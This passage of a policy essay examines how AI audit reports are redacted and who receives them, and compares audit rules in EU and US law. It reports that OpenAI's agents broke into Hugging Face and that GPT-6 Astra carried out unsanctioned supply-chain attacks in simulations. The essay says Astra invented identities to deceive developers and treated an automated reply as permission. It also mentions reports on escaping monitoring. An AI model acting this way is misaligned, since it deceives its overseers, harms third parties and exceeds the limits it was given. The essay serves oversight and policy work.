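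METR's evaluation of GPT-5 went through a similar review. In reply to a reader on the forum LessWrong, Lucas Sato said METR had left out details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report. He said none of this affected the conclusions. A list like this takes a few minutes to write and would be more useful in the report itself.

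METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood, covers a much more serious event, the Hugging Face break-in. It opens by stating that, apart from removals noted in the text, OpenAI took out nothing important to the conclusions. OpenAI had agreed from the start that METR could describe the general scope and terms of the work. OpenAI could remove any other information that wasn't public, and the two sides negotiated wording to describe the gaps.

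The report attributes several of these gaps to OpenAI's intellectual property:

- OpenAI removed some figures from a passage about the very large amount of data.
- It allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, though METR's private report had more than 100. METR paraphrased some of the others and put the paraphrases in curly brackets.
- It removed part of the name that one agent had chosen for itself, which appears in the report as "[big]".

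The brackets help because the report tries to establish what the agents intended, and a paraphrase can make a strange thought sound more sensible than it was. The reason given for the missing name is less helpful. The name may have contained a number that reveals something about OpenAI's systems, but readers can only guess.

METR also disclosed pressures that readers could not have detected from markings in the text. It edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. It also knew that a bad experience could discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and says this influenced its judgement when drafting and redacting. METR stands by its conclusions, which are more credible because it disclosed these pressures.

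OpenAI also limited the report before anyone started writing. The agreed questions didn't cover how well the safeguards worked, how far the break-in spread, or whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were adequate. Leaving out a question can hide more than removing a paragraph, and readers see no sign of the omission unless the auditor lists what it wasn't allowed to examine, as METR did.

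OpenAI released its own 37-page account on the same day as the 91-page independent report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR hadn't seen OpenAI's account before publication, so the investigators had no chance to correct it, although OpenAI could comment on their report and remove parts of it.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* blamed OpenAI for demanding "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access and editorial independence that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash. That comparison is fair for a serious incident that harmed another company, but less convincing for routine audits, because developers might stop inviting them if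 every one worked like a crash investigation.

METR and Redwood worked under tighter terms when they tested OpenAI's internal monitoring the same summer. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report and published only a broad summary, which OpenAI could redact. The Straits Times reports that, unlike in some earlier evaluations, they couldn't independently disclose the redactions. There is a good argument for publishing only a summary, since the full report probably explains how an agent could escape monitoring. Preventing the evaluators from saying that something is missing is much harder to justify. Both groups said they expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

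### A rate without a recipe

An auditor can sometimes avoid arguments over redaction by presenting a result in a form that doesn't help an attacker. For example, in September 2026 UK AISI announced that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software they already trust. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none.

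UK AISI described Astra's behaviour in terms too general to teach a reader how to write the malicious code it used. Astra invented identities to deceive developers, used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews, and delivered malicious code to open-source projects. It occasionally carried out full attacks even after the testers had rewritten the instructions to limit the scope to certain local systems. It often asked for permission, received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated that as approval.

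The published account also included caveats. The testers had switched off the filters meant to block such attacks, and Astra may have behaved differently because it detected signs of a simulation. These caveats are as safe to publish as the rates, and they make the rates much easier to interpret.

The number of runs is another safe and useful detail. For example, 14 attacks in 48 runs and 3 in 48 would produce the percentages for Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. With samples of that size, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 43% for Astra and from 2% to 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. ISED recommends reporting such a range for almost every evaluation, and a developer would have trouble explaining why publishing it is hazardous.

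UK AISI published more detail about a harder test in December. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra took control of a simulated company network in every completed run. The newer model typically needed 15.4 hours and $168. UK AISI said that no security team was watching the network. It also disclosed that a mistake in its own set-up had given the models a better starting position than it intended, which an auditor who wanted to look competent would be tempted to leave out.

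The low cost might encourage criminals, but defenders also need to know about it. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published a companion post urging organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

An auditor can publish a rate more safely when the finding concerns what a model does by itself. When a person has found a way past a safeguard, the auditor may have to publish only that the safeguard failed. Public bodies also have to decide what to publish. In February 2026 UK AISI introduced an automated technique that generates ways past the best-defended systems, so it has to judge how much of its own research others could misuse.

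### Stated reasons and a second reader

Any remedy for excessive redaction should guard against bad behaviour by both developers and auditors. A developer might label every embarrassing passage a hazard, including one about a manager who skipped a safety test. An auditor who has found a clever way past a safeguard might want to publish the whole method, arguing that the public has a right to know.

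A simple remedy is to print the reason beside each redaction. US government agencies already do this when they release records under the Freedom of Information Act, marking deletions with the legal exemption they rely on. An audit report could use labels such as "trade secret", "classified" and "hazard", and state who asked for each removal. Readers could then see if the "hazard" label appeared unusually often in a chapter about management decisions, where they would expect little dangerous information.

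But the developer could still choose a false label, and readers couldn't check it. Even an accurate label can show an attacker where to look, for example if "hazard" appears beside a paragraph about a particular filter. Giving only the number of removals of each kind would be safer for the most sensitive chapters. Labels also don't protect against a reckless auditor who leaves a dangerous passage in the report, because they only mark passages that have been removed.

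Someone independent has to read the redacted text to check whether its label gives the real reason for the redaction. The developer and auditor could choose this reader together before the audit begins and let the reader restore or remove passages. If the reader were a biologist, the developer would have to explain why disclosing a skipped test would create a biological hazard, and the auditor would have to show that publishing a test method would be harmless. An agency would still have to decide about classified passages, and the reader would need a clearance to see them.

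A second reader might leak a hazardous finding, but doesn't have to see every removed passage. Suppose a report has 40 removals and the developer has mislabelled ten of them. If the reader checks ten at random, the chance of missing all the false labels is only about 3.5%. A developer with one thing to hide is harder to catch, because the same random check has only a 25% chance of finding a single false label. The auditor should therefore choose some of the passages to check, since the auditor knows which removals damaged the report most.

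The reader needs to see everything the auditor plans to publish, or the reckless auditor's method could go unnoticed. The review should also have a deadline, perhaps two weeks, so that the developer can't delay a report by arguing about each line.

### A full report for officials

Evaluators can also write different versions for different readers. ISED suggests that developers get detailed findings, governments and other trusted bodies get sensitive information under suitable controls, and the public gets enough to understand the results. METR has already done part of this. After a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, it prepared private reports as well as the public *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

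If the full version also went to a regulator, a developer that used a hazard label to hide the skipped test would hide it only from the public. The regulator could compare the two versions and ask for an explanation. However, the developer might then argue that even more should be removed from the public version because the government already has the details. Officials may also fail to act on what they read, or be unable to talk about it. CAISSI has stopped publishing reports on its own model reviews, so sending it an audit report wouldn't guarantee that anyone outside the government learned more.

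This arrangement would restrain the reckless auditor only if the regulator received the draft before publication and had time to object. A short public summary has less room for a working method, though a method can fit in one sentence. A government office that held every developer's full reports would be an obvious target for thieves.

### Secrecy with a time limit

Time limits on removals work well against a developer that invents hazards to keep findings out of a report. If it had to justify each removal again after six months, it would have to keep arguing that, for example, a manager's decision was too dangerous to publish. OpenAI's two-year limit is too long for this purpose, because a warning about a model is of little use to customers who have stopped using it. The company went from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6.2 Astra within months.

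Two years may be too short for real hazards, since accurate instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous may still be usable in 20 years. Automatic publication would eventually let the reckless auditor publish them. It would be safer to set a date for a specialist to review the passage, and to publish it only if the specialist agrees that the danger has passed. Trade secrets could instead have a fixed limit, extended if the developer can show that competitors still don't have the information.

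A reckless auditor should also have to wait before publishing. An auditor could agree to give the developer and the second reader 30 days to object to anything dangerous in the draft. If the developer objected only to the report's tone, the auditor could publish once the 30 days were over.

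## What do laws require of auditors and their reports?

Contracts between developers and auditors still determine most of who sees what, but legislators have begun to set some of these rules in law. The texts can be compared on five questions: who may audit, what vetting the auditor needs, what the auditor must keep confidential, what a published report may leave out, and who receives the full version. None of the texts appears to require a private auditor to hold a security clearance.

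### Rules in force and rules proposed

Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act of 2024 has let the European Commission itself evaluate general-purpose AI models. A voluntary Code of Practice, which most leading developers have signed, sets out how developers can comply with the Act, and the Code's safety chapter covers outside evaluators.

In the United States, only states have passed laws on frontier models. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both require large developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. But the law firm Akerman pointed out in June that neither state had a clear way to verify that developers follow their plans. Illinois then passed SB 315. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), it requires large frontier developers to hire an independent third party every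 year from 2028 to audit their compliance.

The 2025 versions of two other Californian bills concerned the auditors themselves. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would also have taken complaints about them from the public. SB 813 would have had the state designate private bodies to certify developers. Neither bill relied on clearances, though the details may have changed since.

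Congress hasn't passed anything comparable. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. Cybersecurity Dive reports that it would have CAISI certify "independent verification organizations" to audit large developers. In July they introduced a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), which supplies the text for one part of the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The *FRONTIER Act* is the most detailed American proposal on audits so far.

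The bill went to two House committees, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action by early September. OpenAI supports it, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, who hasn't agreed to the changes. The bill will lapse if it isn't enacted before this Congress ends in early January. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) warns that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

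A federal law could also override some state laws. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as state laws the bill is meant to override. Trahan's rewrite would reportedly override only less strict state laws. The Illinois audits may therefore never begin, or may begin alongside federal ones.

The White House accord of September 2026 is not a law, and AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes it as voluntary.

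### The five questions

The FRONTIER Act has two rows in the table because it creates two kinds of audit. "Large" developers, which have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, would need a yearly audit of whether they follow their own safety plans. "Very large" developers, which have spent at least $10 billion, would also need a licensed organisation to continuously assess whether those plans are good enough. Both categories also have a revenue test. The Great American AI Act has no row because the FRONTIER Act contains the later text.

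| Text | Who may audit | Vetting | Confidentiality | What a public version may leave out | Who gets the full report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission, or independent experts it appoints | Expertise; independence from developers | A legal duty covering trade secrets, security interests and classified information | The Act doesn't require a public report | The Commission |
| EU Code of Practice | Independent evaluators whom the developer chooses | Expertise, experience and sound information security | Evaluators agree to protect commercial secrets | Commercial secrets; details that would weaken safeguards | The Commission, within the limits of the evaluators' confidentiality agreements |
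| Illinois SB 315 | A third party with no financial interest in the developer | Demonstrated competence | Terms the developer sets to protect its secrets and cybersecurity | Passages the developer has a listed reason to remove, such as compliance with another law | The developer; no state body has an explicit right to it |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | No audit required | None | Left to contracts | From the developer's own documents: trade secrets, and details that affect cybersecurity, public safety or national security | No audit report required |
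| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit | A third party with no financial interest in the developer | Demonstrated competence | Terms the developer sets to protect its secrets, cybersecurity, national security or public safety | Trade secrets; details that affect safeguards, cybersecurity, public safety or national security; anything another law protects | The developer and the Commerce Department |
| FRONTIER Act, continuous assessment | A licensed organisation | Independence from the AI industry; technical qualifications | Terms "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and business information | Much the same, plus private personal details | The developer and the Commerce Department at the same time; the Attorney General on request |
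| White House accord | Internal and external auditors | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

### Vetting without clearances

The FRONTIER Act comes closest to a system for vetting auditors. A new official, the under secretary of commerce for AI security, would license the organisations that carry out continuous assessments. Applicants would have to disclose their funding sources, prove their independence from the AI industry and describe their staff's technical qualifications. Subcontractors would have the same obligations. But the bill doesn't require background checks or clearances for the people who work at these organisations. It has no citizenship rule either, so foreign specialists could take part.

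The bill does borrow one idea from the clearance system by requiring officials to limit developers' reports of safety incidents to staff with a "specific need to know". That requirement doesn't cover audit reports, which could contain far more detail about how a safeguard fails. The under secretary would have to write separate rules for handling those reports securely.

In Illinois, the published requirements for auditors cover skill, independence and obeying the developer's security rules. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* mentions reviews on the developer's premises and limits on taking notes and on copying or removing materials. The law lets the developer decide which of these controls to use. A developer could presumably ask for a background check too, but a check strict enough to exclude most qualified auditors would be hard to reconcile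 with the auditor's right to see whatever the audit reasonably requires.

The European texts come closer to requiring checks on individuals. Developers that sign the Code of Practice agree to run background checks on employees and contractors who could read or change the weights of an unreleased model. An auditor with white-box access might count as such a contractor, but one who only asks the model questions probably wouldn't. The Code doesn't require a government to run the checks. The AI Act doesn't require the Commission's outside experts to have clearances, but the Commission's general security rules would require one for any expert who needed access to EU information classified as Confidential or above.

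All these texts leave clearances to the existing rules on classified information. A private auditor needs a clearance only when a government decides to share its secrets, as it might for the classified hacking benchmark under Executive Order 14409.

The FRONTIER Act could also make it easier to recruit an auditor as a spy. Each yearly report must list the people who worked on the audit, and the developer must publish the report after making any redactions. Naming auditors helps readers check for conflicts of interest. But personal privacy isn't a permitted reason for redacting a yearly report, so a developer that wanted to hide the names would have to give another reason, such as a threat to national security. The rules for continuous assessments do allow redactions for privacy.

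### Who sees the unredacted report

In Illinois, state officials might never see an unredacted audit report. DLA Piper (2026) found no provision explicitly giving any state body a right to unredacted copies. The developer only has to keep them, for as long as it deploys a frontier model plus five years. The state's attorney general could probably demand a copy during an investigation, but would first need a reason to open one, and that reason might be in the redacted text.

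The FRONTIER Act is stronger on this point, though its drafting is unclear. One clause entitles the under secretary and the Attorney General to see the yearly audit report, but only in redacted form. Another requires the developer to send the under secretary an unredacted copy of anything it publishes with redactions. Together, the clauses seem to give the Commerce Department the full report and the Justice Department the public version. A court or a later amendment would have to settle whether that was intended.

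The continuous assessments work better. At least every six months, the auditor sends a report to the developer and the under secretary at the same time. The developer therefore can't review the findings first, as OpenAI typically did under its recent contracts, or negotiate over what officials will read. The auditor must also describe any important limits the developer placed on its access.

Sending full reports to the government creates a security risk. If the rule covered five developers, the department would receive at least ten reports a year, each describing the worst weaknesses of a leading model. The bill exempts them from freedom of information requests, but they could still be stolen. State attorneys general could also opt in to receive assessment reports. The developer would send them a redacted copy, but a separate clause entitles them to the reports that auditors submit to the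 under secretary and doesn't specify that these must be redacted. If 30 attorneys general opted in and received full versions, a hazardous finding could reach 30 more offices, and the bill doesn't require vetting for their staff.

The European Commission has the full results of any evaluation it runs or commissions, because the evaluators work for it. This avoids relying on auditors who depend on the developer for work. The Commission can request access to the model through an interface or other technical means, including access to source code, and can fine a developer that refuses. But it can use this power only to investigate systemic risks, or when a developer's documents don't give it enough information to judge compliance, so developers will still arrange most evaluations under the Code.

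### Reasons for removing a passage

American legislators have chosen similar grounds for redaction. A developer may remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The FRONTIER Act adds "risk-prevention mechanisms", meaning the safeguards themselves. These grounds cover all three kinds of sensitive material that an auditor encounters, including hazardous findings, which fall under public safety.

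The ground for redacting information about risk-prevention mechanisms is the easiest to abuse. A developer might use it to hide how a filter works, but also to hide that the filter was switched off for a month. The bill guards against this in continuous assessments by allowing only "reasonably necessary" redactions, but its rules for the yearly audit don't include that limit.

The Illinois law also requires developers to describe the character and justification of each redaction, but only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction", as DLA Piper quotes it. This exception keeps the descriptions from guiding an attacker, but it also gives developers an excuse to be vague.

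The FRONTIER Act would let the Attorney General, or a state attorney general who has opted in, ask the under secretary to review a redaction in a continuous assessment. The auditor would have no right to request a review. The under secretary would have 30 days to decide whether the redaction followed the rules, and could read the full report in private. The under secretary would be almost an independent second reader, but is a political appointee whose department also promotes American industry. A developer that published an improperly redacted report could face a fine of up to $1 million a day.

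All of these rules allow a developer to remove some material from a report, but none requires it to remove hazardous findings. If an auditor described a way past a safeguard in an appendix, the developer's lawyers could leave it in because they didn't recognise the danger. The FRONTIER Act gives the developer 30 days to publish the report and doesn't require a biologist or a hacking expert to read it first. Such mistakes would probably be rare, because developers have strong reasons of their own to keep these methods secret.

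The developer's power to set security rules for auditors has a similar gap. For the yearly audit, the developer may set rules to protect public safety, national security or its own secrets. For the continuous assessments, which go much deeper, the bill lists only trade secrets and confidential business information. A rule requiring auditors to store working misuse pathways on an offline device might still qualify, because a developer can argue that an unfixed weakness is confidential business information. Adding public safety to the list would be simpler than relying on that argument.

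### Seventy-two hours to report a danger

Under the FRONTIER Act, a licensed auditor who decides that a model poses an "imminent catastrophic risk" must refer the matter to the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then order the developer to stop developing or using the model. Anthropic has proposed its own federal bill with a similar deadline, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

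The duty covers only catastrophic risks, meaning those that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The deadline runs from when the auditor reaches a conclusion, rather than when a tester first sees a worrying answer. This gives the auditor time to consult a specialist, but a slow auditor could also put off the conclusion.

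Most hazardous findings also wouldn't trigger the separate rules on incidents. The FRONTIER Act defines a critical safety incident as the theft of or tampering with a model's weights, a catastrophe that has already caused harm, a loss of control, or a model deceiving its developer outside a test. A tester who gets past a biological safeguard hasn't caused any of these. California's SB 53 also defines incidents narrowly. Goyal and colleagues note that even OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face didn't trigger its reporting duty.

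An auditor with a legal duty to report a finding may also be bound by contract to keep it confidential. Suppose a licensed auditor concludes on a Monday that a model will help almost anyone make a dangerous virus. The bill would require the auditor to tell the commerce secretary by Thursday. But the auditor's contract forbids sharing the developer's confidential information without its written consent, and the developer thinks the auditor is wrong. One subsection of the bill allows confidentiality requirements and another requires the referral, but the bill doesn't state which prevails.

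A court would probably rule that the duty to make the referral overrides the contract, because a private contract can't normally cancel a duty that Congress has imposed. That may not reassure a small nonprofit facing a much richer company. The bill protects licensed auditors from lawsuits over losses that result when a catastrophic risk becomes real. If the auditor raises a false alarm, no such loss occurs, so the protection doesn't clearly cover a claim that the auditor broke its contract. The auditor is therefore most exposed when it reports early and turns out to be wrong, a risk the law should encourage it to take.

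The yearly auditor is in a worse position, with no duty to report a danger to anyone. An auditor who happens to find a misuse pathway is bound by the confidentiality terms and can't cite a conflicting duty. Summaries of the Illinois law don't describe such a duty either.

Secrecy law creates a different problem, because a developer can't waive it. If the auditor's conclusion depends on classified information, only the government can decide who may receive it, so an auditor could commit a crime by reporting exactly as the bill requires. Reporting to the commerce secretary is easy, since the auditor could use a secure channel. But when an auditor withdraws an earlier favourable assessment, the bill requires a supplementary report to go to the under secretary and the developer at the same time, and the developer's staff may have no clearances. State attorneys general may also opt in to receive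 the referrals.

The bill deals with this elsewhere. When the secretary reports an emergency order to Congress, the report must be unclassified as far as possible but may have a classified annex. The same arrangement would work for auditors. A sentence stating that no agreement may prevent or penalise a report that an auditor makes to the government in good faith could solve the contract problem.

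### Protection for people who report dangers

California protects employees of frontier developers who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of SB 53, if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company, and the developer can't use a contract to stop them. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports.

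That list doesn't include disclosures to outside evaluators. An OpenAI researcher who warned METR about a failing safeguard would have to look for protection elsewhere, even if METR was there to find such failures. This gap matters after the dismissals of October 2026, whatever those researchers did or didn't share. A law that requires audits could usefully treat an honest answer to an auditor's question as a protected report.

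Illinois's whistleblower duties begin in January 2027, a year before the audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) describes protections and internal reporting processes for "covered employees" and a ban on retaliation against people who disclose violations in good faith. Connecticut has also passed whistleblower protections, according to Tam's *United States*.

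Outside auditors get much less protection from these laws, because they don't work for the developer. New York's general whistleblower law is broader than most and covers individual contractors as well as employees, so it could protect a freelance tester whom a developer hired directly. It is less likely to protect an audit organisation's employee who reports on a developer, because it protects workers who report on their own employer.

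The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects any individual who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of the law. An auditor who believed that a developer had lied in a legally required safety report could rely on this protection. It is less useful for a hazardous finding, because a model can be dangerous even if its developer has broken no law.

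The federal proposals differ on whistleblower protections. The Great American AI Act draft included them, but the FRONTIER Act has none. Anthropic's proposed bill would require developers to protect whistleblowers. Congress could still combine the proposals.

European law gives auditors more protection. The EU's whistleblower directive of 2019 covers breaches of the AI Act and protects self-employed people and those who work for a company's contractors and suppliers. Someone who reasonably believes that a report is necessary to reveal a breach isn't liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement, and no agreement can take that protection away. The person usually has to report to the company or the authorities before going public, unless the danger is imminent or obvious. The directive covers reports of breaches, not of dangers in general. But the AI Act requires developers of the most capable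 models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a developer that ignored a serious finding might well be in breach.

None of these protections permits anyone to publish classified material. The European directive doesn't change national rules on classified information, and a US state can't authorise anyone to disclose federal secrets. US law does let some federal employees and contractors take classified concerns to an inspector general (an independent watchdog within an agency) or, by a set procedure, to the intelligence committees of Congress. It also forbids officials to revoke a clearance to punish a lawful report. These routes suit auditors who work under a government contract, but an auditor hired by an AI company may find that no inspector general is responsible for the complaint.
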